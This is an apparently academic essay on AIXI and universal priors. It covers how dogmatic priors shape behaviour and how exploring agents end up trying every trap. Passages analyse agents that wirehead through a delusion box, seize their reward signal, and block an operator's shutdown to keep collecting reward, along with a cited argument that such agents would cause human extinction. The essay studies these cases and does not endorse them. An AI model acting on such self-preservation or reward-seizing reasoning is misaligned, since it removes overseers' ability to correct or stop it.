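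Finally, people can correct AIXI's misconceptions by supplying a suitable history instead of leaving it to find out for itself, because it learns to predict the consequences of whatever actions occur, no matter who chose them.

This last claim holds for the dogmatic prior of 2015, which is a good test of it. If a supplied history contains a single press of the right button followed by a reward of 0.4, the weight of hell falls from 0.999 to 0.

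The correction becomes much harder if hell punishes only departures after step one million and behaves like the ordinary mixture before that. This adds few bits to the program because one million is such a regular number. However many times the supervisor forces the agent to press the right button before then, the weight of this hell doesn't change. After step one million, the agent begins to obey. One more forced departure would free it, but the supervisor has to know that it is needed, and another dogma might start even later.

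Training works well against a bad prior unless an adversary has designed the prior to outlast the training. For an example without an adversary, suppose that the weight of the dogmas is spread over all starting times T in proportion to 1/(T(T+1)), and that the history includes departures with ordinary results throughout its first million steps. The dogmas that have yet to start then hold about a millionth of the original weight. If the ordinary mixture began with a weight of 1/1024, it now has about a thousand times their weight.

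The defense also works only for actions that a supervisor can safely demonstrate, which rules out actions such as destroying the sun. A supervisor who decides which actions are safe to demonstrate relies on knowledge that did not come from the agent's prior. The defense thus shows that AIXI can be corrected, but it makes the supervisor responsible for what AIXI believes.

Paul Christiano argues that the universal prior is "malign" because some short programs simulate whole universes, whose inhabitants might try to influence anyone who makes predictions with that prior. From the same perspective, his argument can be read as a needlessly complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration, which the 2015 result already shows.

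### Computable predictors may never agree

The choice of prior can matter even for prediction, which seemed safe because all versions of Solomonoff's predictor agree in the long run. Supporters of the predictor have a standard answer to the objection that it depends on the choice of machine, which is that the differences disappear as data accumulate. When critics object that no computer can run it, supporters usually answer that computers can run approximations. A dilemma from the philosophy of science is that these two answers conflict, because the approximations need not agree even in the long run.

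The reason goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that checks which bit the predictor gives the higher probability and prints the other one. The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero, although a simple program generates it.

Laplace's rule of succession is an old formula that sets the probability of a 1 at (number of ones so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). If ties go to 0, Putnam's recipe applied to this rule produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and Laplace's rule never learns the pattern. Suppose a second predictor gives half of its initial weight to Laplace's rule and half to the hypothesis that the bits alternate. After ten bits, it gives a probability of more than 99.9 percent that the next bit is 0, while Laplace's rule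 still gives exactly 1/2. Their predictions never converge, however much of this sequence they are given.

Solomonoff's predictors avoid this because each gives some weight to everything the others treat as possible. No computable predictor can give weight to every computable sequence, and two approximations may leave out different ones. If they do, at least one of them assigns a positive probability to the two approaching complete disagreement as evidence accumulates.

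One could require all approximations to miss the same patterns. For example, the predictions of two mixtures over the same list of computable predictors converge if both mixtures give every predictor a positive weight. But the list rules out some computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff's method was supposed to make no such assumption. One could also say that the agent's real beliefs are the uncomputable ones and that the approximations only report them, but it is doubtful that a physical system can have beliefs that no computation could represent or act on.

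Long-run agreement therefore holds for an ideal predictor that nobody can build, so anyone who builds an approximation needs a reason to choose one machine over another. The problem is worse for AIXI because the 2015 theorems apply even to the ideal agent.

### Simplicity from where one stands

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give up the search for an absolute notion of simplicity. They observe that any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can always design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever is most probable under the prior.

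One example is a function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and most people would guess that it also leaves 0 unchanged. But a cubic formula, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, fits the three observations equally well and turns 0 into 9. In total, 19^16 functions fit, and they are evenly divided over the 19 possible answers. Past experience with other functions helps only if one already assumes something about how the next function relates to them. This also limits what an agent can gain by learning its own reference machine, since it needs an initial bias to learn at all.

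Ebtekar and colleagues propose accessibility in place of simplicity. A piece of information is accessible if a short string can point to it. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a brief command can fetch it from the internet, and for someone who knows the play, the title is enough. Accessibility depends on the information one already has, which they call an information vantage point. They model this as a universal machine U with an extra tape q that holds all the background information, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. Programs can look things up on the tape, so a short program can use a large library.

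Their main theorem measures a predictor's loss in bits. A predictor that gave probability 1/8 to what then happened loses 3 bits. Let M^q be Solomonoff's predictor with access to q, and let p be the code of any rival. On any data x,

loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x) + a constant

where I(p : x) is the information about x that p contains and q does not. A rival whose code includes next year's sports results can win by a wide margin, but nobody is in a position to write it. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information from nothing, even with the help of random numbers.

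They conclude that there is no need to worry about picking the wrong machine. If a more suitable machine is available, the tape already contains an interpreter for it, which a short program can find. This avoids Müller's renaming problem, because the tape records which encodings people actually use. It also makes precise the idea that a machine carries knowledge.

The theorem is about prediction, however, and an obedient agent with Leike's version of the dogmatic prior gives every percept exactly the same probability as it would with the ordinary prior, so its loss is the same. If the agent disobeys, its loss could grow by at most ten bits with ε = 1/1024, which is small enough to be covered by the theorem's constant. An agent can therefore make the best predictions available to it and still press the left button forever.

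## What the results mean for claims of predictable drives

Several researchers have argued that sufficiently capable AI systems will protect themselves, gather resources and take control of their own rewards, whatever goals their designers give them. AIXI often serves as the model of such a system. But with a suitable universal prior, AIXI follows almost any policy, including one of letting people switch it off, as long as it expects some reward from doing so. Whether this refutes the researchers' arguments depends on what they assume about the agent's beliefs.

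### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", though they need not resemble instincts. They follow from reasoning about means and ends, so *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* prefers to call them unintended instrumental actions.

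*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) states the case for self-protection as a single conditional: if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play once someone turns it off, then it should try to prevent being turned off. Omohundro reports that a nine-year-old nephew easily followed the argument.

The conditional has one premise about the robot's goal and one about the world, but an agent can act only on what it believes about the world. Suppose the robot believes that its owner will turn it back on tomorrow but will scrap it if it resists. By the same reasoning, it should let the owner turn it off.

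*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) applies the argument to goals. A chess robot would resist a change that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But a system may accept new goals if it is convinced that the alternative, such as a shutdown, is worse for its current ones. A very poor system, for example, might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. The paper describes such situations as rare and artificial. A dogmatic prior gives an agent a similar reason to follow a given policy, because it makes the agent nearly certain that deviating would lead to ruin. Such a prior exists for every computable policy.

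### From reward to survival

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau derived similar behavior for agents modeled on AIXI. They imagined a delusion box, a programmable device between the agent and the rest of the world. The agent can use it to change its own observations, including its reward. An agent that maximizes reward would program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.

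Let P be the probability that such a box exists, and let r be the average reward the agent expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, since a working box yields 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), since no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r)

For an agent that expects 0.5 without the box, the threshold is 2/3.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to assign the box the probability their argument requires. A dogmatic prior can prevent this. If the prior favors environments that punish any attempt to program the box, with ε = 1/1024, the agent gives a working box a probability of at most 1/1025. It never tries the box, so the probability never rises to the required 2/3.

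Ring and Orseau then made the agent mortal by letting the environment overwrite its code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that sets the box to show a reward of 0. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step while its original code is intact, and 0 once the code is replaced. Maximizing reward is then the same as preserving the code, so the agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive.

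They argued this for an optimal agent that knows its environment, and thought it reasonable to expect a learning agent to behave similarly and become identical in the limit. They call their results statements and arguments rather than theorems and proofs. Another of their arguments shows why learning agents may behave differently. In one environment, choosing action 0 deletes the agent's code for a single step. An agent that seeks only survival eventually stops choosing 0 for good, so if the environment later changes, it never finds out, even if the change matters for its survival.

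### Taking control of the reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts from an ambiguity in rewards. People may send a reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward is itself what counts. No observation can refute that conclusion, and it gives the agent an incentive to intervene in how it receives its reward.

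Cohen listed the assumptions behind the argument in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning and to act rationally on that understanding.
3. It is not likely to have a large initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal, in favor of the goal its designers intended.
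4. An experiment that tells these two hypotheses apart is possible, and it costs little according to both.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a suboptimal one in a game that it is possible to win.

From these, Cohen concludes that an advanced agent that plans for the long term in an unknown environment would cause everyone to die. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

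The third and fourth assumptions concern the agent's beliefs. Take an agent that plays chess on a computer, wins half its games and so expects a value of 0.5. Its reward may come from winning, or from the memory cell that records whether it has won. To find out, the agent could change the cell without winning. Suppose this costs it one step's reward, that it discounts with a factor of 0.9, and that controlling the cell would bring 1 per step if the cell is the source. With probability p for that hypothesis, the experiment has a value of

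0.9 × (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5)

This exceeds 0.5 if p is above 1/9. With a discount factor of 0.99, a probability of just over 1 percent is enough. A patient agent therefore experiments unless its prior is heavily biased against the memory cell, and the third assumption excludes such a bias. A dogmatic prior can prevent the experiment even when the two hypotheses are equally probable, by making the agent nearly certain that touching the cell leads to hell. Such a prior violates the fourth assumption.

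Cohen acknowledges that the third assumption can fail. An agent that has seen nothing but chessboards would probably be strongly biased toward the hypothesis that reward comes from winning, because a world consisting only of a chessboard is much simpler to specify than a world with a computer that simulates one. In estimates deliberately optimistic about human survival, Cohen gave a 25 percent chance that the assumption would fail for at least 35 percent of the extremely advanced agents that incautious developers run. Cohen expects it to hold more often for agents that do economically useful work. These agents generally have to model the real world, and many will probably start from pre-trained models of it, so the hypothesis that reward comes from a physical signal takes little extra information to specify. Cohen adds that dismissing reasonable hypotheses without evidence is dogmatic, and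 that dogmatism tends to harm general competence.

### One reward function, two priors

A robot's reward at each step is proportional to the number of parcels it sorts, up to a maximum of 1. It gets 0.6 per step at its present speed and 0 per step while it is off. An operator reaches for the switch, and the robot can allow or block the shutdown. Suppose an ordinary universal mixture ξ, given everything the robot has seen, gives a probability of 0.01 that the operator would turn the robot back on almost at once and 0.99 that it would stay off forever. Allowing the shutdown then has a value of 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, and blocking it has a value of 0.6, so the robot blocks it.

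With a dogmatic prior for the policy "sort parcels and never block" and ε = 1/1024, the robot lets the operator switch it off. The theorem applies only if the value of following the policy, according to ξ, is above ε. Here that value is 0.006, about six times ε. Allowing the shutdown keeps this value, while the value of blocking it falls to 0.6/1025 ≈ 0.0006.

A prior can also make the robot resist when an ordinary one would not. Suppose that the shutdown is brief maintenance, after which the robot sorts faster, so that ξ gives allowing a value of 0.65. The table shows both cases:

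| Shutdown | Prior | Value of allowing | Value of blocking | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably final | Ordinary | 0.006 | 0.6 | Block |
| Probably final | Dogma against blocking | 0.006 | 0.0006 | Allow |
| Maintenance | Ordinary | 0.65 | 0.6 | Allow |
| Maintenance | Dogma against allowing | 0.0006 | 0.6 | Block |

The reward function is the same in all four rows.

The condition on expected reward makes obedience hardest to produce where the robot would lose the most reward by obeying. If ξ put the chance of a restart at 0.0001, allowing the shutdown would be worth 0.00006, which is less than ε, and the robot would block it. An ε of 2^(−15) would restore obedience but require five more bits. Because a universal mixture never rules out that rewards will continue, a small enough ε exists for any fixed number of steps. But hell and being off both bring a reward of 0, so with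 rewards between 0 and 1, no prior can make a robot prefer a shutdown it is certain is final to an action that offers any chance of further reward.

Cohen's point about competence counts against a dogma such as "always press left", but a dogma can be much narrower. The false environment could punish only blocking and give every other action its ordinary results. A plan that never involves blocking would then have the same value under the dogmatic prior as under ξ, and the robot would choose among such plans exactly as an ordinary AIXI would. It would refrain from blocking as long as the best of these plans was worth more than ε, so it could become extremely good at sorting parcels without ever blocking the operator's hand.

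Maximizing reward under a universal prior therefore does not by itself entail any particular drive. This is an inference from the theorem, since Leike and Hutter wrote about rewards and optimality and did not discuss drives. Other work has come close to this inference. Hutter suggested in 2012 that a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain would probably kill itself if raised to believe it would go to heaven, and probably would not if raised to believe in hell. He also asked whether such a robot could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) notes that whether AIXI avoids traps or is steered into them depends on its prior, and cites the 2015 theorem for this.

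### Agents that know what their actions do

Omohundro could reply that his argument applies only to agents with a roughly accurate model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways than by seizing its reward. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves in the head while trying to dry their hair, but this wouldn't show that they didn't want to live.

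The obedient robot is in the same position. It lets the operator switch it off because it is almost certain that blocking the operator leads to ruin, and it tries to avoid ruin, as Omohundro predicts. In this sense the robot still has the drive to avoid ruin, but the dogmatic prior misdirects it.

The reply is sound, but it makes the drive less useful for prediction. To predict whether the robot will block the switch, an operator has to know what the robot believes about blocking, and its skill at other things is a poor guide to those beliefs. On-policy convergence makes the robot's predictions accurate for the actions it takes, but doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about blocking, which it has never done.

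Even accurate information, such as a manual stating that blocking has no bad consequences, would not correct the robot. The manual is a percept like any other, so reading it does not change the weight of the false environment as long as the robot obeys.

### Three readings of a drive claim

If the claim that capable agents protect themselves means that every agent with a universal prior does so, the theorem refutes it, because the parcel robot has a universal prior and lets the operator switch it off. Omohundro's own wording is more careful. He allows for designers who explicitly counteract the drive, as one does by choosing a dogmatic prior to make a robot obedient. An unintended dogma that came with a carelessly chosen programming language would be a real exception to his claim. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that AIXI would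 arguably seek power at its creators' expense no matter what form of rewards they chose. The "arguably" is needed, because the claim covers all forms of reward but does not address the prior.

The statement may instead cover only agents with accurate beliefs about what happens if they resist and if they do not. The theorem does not affect this narrower claim, because the dogmatic agent's belief about resisting is false. But the claim needs separate support for assuming that advanced agents will hold accurate beliefs about actions they have never taken. Cohen's third and fourth assumptions provide part of that support for one kind of action, so the theorem weakens the 2022 argument less than it weakens a claim about AIXI in general.

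Finally, the statement may be about typical priors. The dogmas might cancel out, since for each dogma against blocking there is one against allowing that takes about as many bits to describe. Suppose a single prior gives nearly half its weight to each. When the shutdown is probably final, allowing is worth about 0.5 × 0.006 = 0.003 and blocking about 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the robot blocks, as it would with an ordinary prior.

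But the two dogmas could also occur in different priors. If half of all robots had one dogma and half had the other, half would allow the shutdown. Deciding between these possibilities requires a measure over priors, or a rule for how much each prior counts. Müller tried to derive a similar measure from mathematics alone and proved that none exists for the set of all universal machines. Until someone justifies a measure over priors, the claim about typical priors remains undecided.

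### Death and the range of rewards

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an agent's self-protection depends on the scale of its rewards as well as the accuracy of its beliefs. In a semimeasure, the probabilities of the next percept can sum to less than 1. The paper interprets the shortfall, which is the probability that no further percept arrives, as the probability that the agent dies. It proves that for an agent that maximizes value, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives reward 0 forever.

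Death has a value of 0, so no outcome is worse if all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Martin and colleagues proved that in this case, an agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that leads to certain and immediate death if some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, death is the best possible outcome, and the same agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

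Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 per step or jump off a cliff and die, which is worth 0. The agent stays. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes staying worth −0.5 but leaves jumping at 0, so the agent jumps. Such a shift normally makes no difference, because it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. Here the formula implicitly fixes a dead agent's reward at 0, so the shift lowers only the value of staying. If the designers model death as an explicit state and lower its reward to −1 as well, the agent stays again.

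The agent in these two theorems knows the truth from the start, so it has no false beliefs. The theorems fit Omohundro's conditional, which applies only if the agent loses something by being switched off. Whether a universal agent loses anything depends on a convention that most designers would consider harmless.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the convention might serve as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

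AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, also misjudges death for a reason unrelated to dogmatic priors. Suppose an environment carries a 10 percent risk of death at each step, and compare it with an otherwise identical environment that has no such risk. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment against the safe one by 0.9. If the odds start out even, they are about 1 to 100 after 44 steps. Only the agent's death would shift them back, and the agent can't observe that. Martin and colleagues proved that with the standard prior 2^(−K), AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying goes to zero for the actions it takes, whatever the true risk is. On-policy convergence makes AIXI's other predictions accurate in the long run, but its estimate of this risk can become less accurate the longer it lives.

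The agent's estimate of its chance of dying need not fall for actions it does not take. An agent that never jumps off the cliff receives the same percepts whether or not the fall is deadly, so it may go on believing that a jump would kill it even as it becomes sure that it will live forever.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the shortfall corresponds to a chance of death, and they consider it equally natural to read the shortfall as ignorance about what comes next. In their example of a perilous environment, the agent has two actions. One always gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), and the rewards are not rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

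Always taking the safe action is worth 1. What the perilous action is worth, if the agent always takes it, depends on how one treats the shortfall:

| Treatment of the shortfall | Value of the perilous action |
|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the lowest possible reward (here 1) from then on | 4/3 |
| Normalization, which ignores the possibility that percepts stop | 2 |

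Wyeth and Hutter calculate the first value, and the other two follow from the definitions they discuss. An agent choosing between these two policies picks the safe one if the shortfall is treated as death, and the one that takes the risk at every step under either of the other treatments.

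## Exploration as a remedy, and its danger

A dogmatic prior controls AIXI's behavior because AIXI never takes the action that would refute the prior. An obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Theorists have designed several agents that do this and eventually act almost optimally, whichever reference machine defines their prior. Leike examined eight notions of optimality and concluded that only asymptotic optimality, the kind these agents achieve, is both nontrivial and objective. But an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will also try actions that can destroy it.

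### How exploration overcomes a prior

On-policy convergence means that a Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of its own policy. If that policy takes every course of action with some probability, the agent learns to predict the results of all of them. It then sees evidence against its false beliefs about actions, as it would if it were only predicting.

Suppose that, in the choice between the two arms, the right arm is good and pays nine times out of ten, but the prior gives this a probability of only 2^(−1000). Each payment multiplies the odds that the arm is good by 9, and each failure divides them by 9, so ten tries typically multiply the odds by 9^8, or about 2^25. After about 400 tries the odds are even. A bias of a thousand bits thus delays the agent by about 400 tries, much as it causes a predictor to make at most a thousand errors.

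The time needed for 400 tries depends on how often the agent explores. If it tries the right arm in 1 percent of all steps, it needs about 40,000 steps. If it tries the arm with probability 1/t at step t, the expected number of tries by step T is roughly the natural logarithm of T, so 400 tries take about 10^174 steps.

The agent also has to keep exploring forever, because the environment may change after it stops. Leike explains that a period of exploration must sometimes last an entire effective horizon, since a reward may come only after a long series of actions.

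Random exploration at a falling rate does not always achieve this. Suppose the right button has an unusual effect only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t. On average, it explores at these steps 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 time in total, but there is about a 29 percent chance that it never does. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out this weakness and add that an agent whose exploration rate falls more slowly may still miss rarer events. Several of the successful agents therefore base their exploration on how much they still have to learn.

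### BayesExp

Lattimore and Hutter's weakly asymptotically optimal agent worked only in deterministic environments. Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) also works in random ones. It combines AIXI with an agent that seeks only knowledge. This second agent maximizes its expected information gain, the number of bits by which it expects its uncertainty about the environment to fall.

At each decision, BayesExp compares the largest information gain it can expect with a threshold ε_t, which declines toward zero over time:

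- If the expected gain is above ε_t, BayesExp follows the most informative policy until only a fraction ε_t of the remaining discount weight is left.
- Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would and then compares again.

Information gain differs from surprise. An agent that knows a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss, but it learns nothing about its environment from watching the tosses. Leike notes that such noise distracts agents that seek unpredictable percepts.

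The impatient agent gave up on the better arm after a single failure, which left it with a probability of about 0.027 that the arm was good, or 0.18 bits of uncertainty. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1, a burst of exploration lasts 22 steps. That many tries would almost certainly reveal what kind of arm it is, so the expected gain is close to 0.18 bits, which exceeds the threshold. In the same position, BayesExp therefore tries the arm again, although it expects to lose reward.

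If the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so its bursts of exploration become rarer. Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than time and the threshold declines slowly enough. Geometric discounting meets the first condition because its horizon is constant. Leike and Hutter stress that the result does not depend on the reference machine.

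### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed a different way to explore in 1933, for problems like the choice between two arms. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended it to any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The agent repeats three steps:

1. It draws one environment at random, using the current weights as probabilities.
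2. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. It updates the weights on what it has seen.

With ε = 1/1024, a dogmatic prior leaves about a thousandth of the weight to ordinary environments, so the agent samples one of them about once in a thousand draws. If the best policy for that environment departs from the dogma, the agent departs from it too, and the first percept that is inconsistent with hell reduces the dogma's weight to zero.

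More generally, when the agent acts on an environment that predicts too much reward, the lower rewards it receives are evidence against that environment. An environment that predicts too little reward may keep its weight for a while, because the agent may see nothing unusual while acting on it. But the true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps drawing it or others like it, and the higher rewards it then receives are evidence against the pessimistic environments.

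Leike and colleagues proved that the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, which requires that

E[V_μ^*(h_t) − V_μ^π(h_t)] → 0

Such an agent may make infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the probability of making one at step t approaches zero. Weak asymptotic optimality instead limits the share of time spent on mistakes, and neither property implies the other.

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it follows each guess for a whole horizon. Suppose the left button gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent's prior allows for the possibility that pressing the right button twice in a row unlocks a higher reward. The agent will test this infinitely often. If there is no higher reward, the best action after the first press is to return to the left button, but the agent always presses the right button again. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value falls at least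 0.045 short of the optimum each time.

The search can also lose far more reward than it gains. Suppose there are 1,001 arms. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9 stays with the first arm, so over 1,000 steps it gets 10 less reward than the best arm would give. Leike and colleagues estimate that Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, and so gets about 500 less.

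### Recoverable environments

Asymptotic optimality puts no limit on how much reward an agent loses while it learns. The usual measure of that loss is regret, the difference between the highest total reward any policy can expect over m steps and the total the agent can expect. One trap is enough to make regret grow in proportion to m. For their bound on regret, Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is recoverable:

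sup_π | E^{π*}[V*(h_t)] − E^π[V*(h_t)] | → 0

Here π* is the optimal policy, V*(h_t) is the best value still available after the history h_t, and sup_π gives the largest difference over all policies π. The formula compares an agent that has acted optimally up to step t with one that has acted as badly as possible. In a recoverable environment, the difference between the best values still available to them vanishes. An environment in which one wrong action leads to hell is not recoverable.

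Under this assumption, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has an average regret per step that goes to zero. This result also requires that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

Recoverability depends on how the agent discounts future rewards as well as on the environment. Suppose a robot can wander into a closet and needs ten steps without reward to get out. With a discount factor of 0.9, those ten steps always account for 65 percent of the remaining weight, so the environment is not recoverable, even though the robot can always get out. With weights of e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows roughly as √t. The ten steps then account for about 0.5 percent of the remaining weight at step one million, and ever less after that.

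### A strongly optimal agent

The agent that Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019 is called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. At every step it considers expeditions of every length m, each chosen to bring the largest expected information gain over m steps. It includes expeditions that could have begun a few steps earlier. Inq takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

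min { 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a constant. The rest of the time it acts as AIXI would.

The fraction keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1, and the information gain makes exploration die out as the agent runs out of things to learn. To ensure this, Cohen and colleagues give complex environments slightly less weight than 2^(−K), which keeps the initial uncertainty finite.

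Inq decides again at each step whether to explore, rather than committing to an expedition. Starting to explore therefore doesn't lower its value for a whole horizon, whereas in Thompson sampling it does. This lets Inq achieve strong asymptotic optimality as long as its horizon is bounded. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can achieve it in all computable environments.

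Long expeditions are extremely rare under this rule. At any step, Inq chooses a particular ten-step expedition with probability at most 1/1,100. To complete it by this rule alone, Inq has to choose it ten times in a row, which has probability less than 10^(−30).

In experiments, a simplified version of the agent searched a grid for a square that paid out three times in four. On a 10-by-10 grid, it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20-by-20 grid, it matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think this is because the Thompson sampler often sampled a hypothesis that put the paying square beyond the six steps it could plan ahead, and then moved at random.

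### Exploring at a fixed rate

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent that predicts its own rewards instead of modeling its environment. For each available action, AIQI estimates the discounted reward it will receive if it takes that action and then acts as usual. It takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − τ and a random action with probability τ, which never falls.

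Because τ is constant, AIQI cannot miss the button that matters only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. It has the same chance of exploring at each of these steps, and there are infinitely many of them. But it also never stops losing some reward to random actions. Its guarantee therefore allows for a margin: with probability 1, its shortfall from the best achievable value is in the limit no larger than a chosen ε. For a discount factor γ, Kim and Lee's proof requires

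τ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, AIQI may explore in at most one step out of a thousand.

The proof also requires a grain of truth, which means that AIQI's prior must give positive weight to a correct predictor of AIQI's own rewards. Exploration can correct a weight that is far too small, but not a weight of zero. AIQI's rewards depend on its actions, which depend on its predictions, which depend on the prior, so the condition is partly about the prior itself. Kim and Lee solve this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, and that answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction.

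### Doubts about the goal

Leike and Hutter recommended extra exploration in their 2015 paper, but they also questioned whether asymptotic optimality is worth having. They observed that an agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal by entering a trap where the best policy is simple, even if the rewards there are very low, because no other policy could do better from then on.

They also objected that weak asymptotic optimality requires excessive exploration. BayesExp has to take actions even when it assigns a high probability to their being extremely harmful or dangerous. Suppose it assigns a probability of 99 percent to a liquid being poison and 1 percent to it being a miracle cure. Its uncertainty is then about 0.08 bits. If drinking the liquid would reveal which it is, BayesExp drinks once its threshold has fallen below 0.08 bits, because its exploration policy ignores reward.

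In 2016, Leike and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own result. They wrote that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain hidden treasure.

### Why the agent has to try everything

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues turned this warning into a theorem. The central lemma concerns an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all environments with computable probabilities. If a situation keeps recurring in the true environment and a program can recognize it, the agent will carry out any given computable plan, such as pressing a red button, in that situation infinitely often.

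1. Suppose that it does so only finitely often, say seven times.
2. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like μ until the agent presses the red button for the eighth time, and that gives reward 1 forever from then on.
3. The agent sees the same things in ν as in μ, so it acts in the same way and never presses the button an eighth time.
4. Whenever the situation recurs in ν, pressing the button has a value of 1. The agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin, provided that μ does not already offer nearly maximal reward.
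5. The agent's shortfall in ν therefore does not vanish, which contradicts the assumption that it is strongly asymptotically optimal.

For plans of several steps, the argument goes one step at a time. An agent that carries out the first step infinitely often must also carry out the first two infinitely often, and so on up to the whole plan.

The argument works because ν is computable and fits everything the agent has seen. An agent that must succeed in every computable environment cannot dismiss the possibility that one more try will lead to heaven.

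The theorem has two conditions:

- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all environments with computable probabilities, which includes the true one.
- The true environment contains no heaven. Formally, with probability 1, the limit superior of the agent's value is below 1, so its value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as such rewards do not fill most of its effective horizon.

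Under these conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event remains accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a certain computable plan of fixed length would cause the event with probability above some fixed ε > 0. By the lemma, the agent carries out such a plan infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand separate attempts is at most about 0.00004, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

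For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues proved a slightly weaker version, in which the situation has to recur in a positive share of all steps. They add that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even if the environment contains a heaven. AIQI is optimal only up to a margin, so the theorem does not cover it directly, but its fixed rate of exploration has the same effect. With two actions, one fatal, and an exploration rate of τ = 0.001, AIQI takes the fatal action with probability at least 0.0005 at each step, so its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is less than 1 percent.

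The theorem holds for every event, so it does not depend on how one defines destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. They argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it had no way to destroy itself. A person, for example, can do so even with access to very few objects.

This interpretation is more open to dispute than the proof. A fence can prevent falls from a cliff without incapacitating anyone. But anyone who relies on fences has to block every danger before the agent tries it, and an open environment may contain too many to find.

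### One fatal action

The simplest case needs only one fatal action. Suppose an agent takes it with probability 1/t at each step t, starting at step 2. Its chance of still being alive after step T is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/T) = 1/2 × 2/3 × … × (T − 1)/T = 1/T

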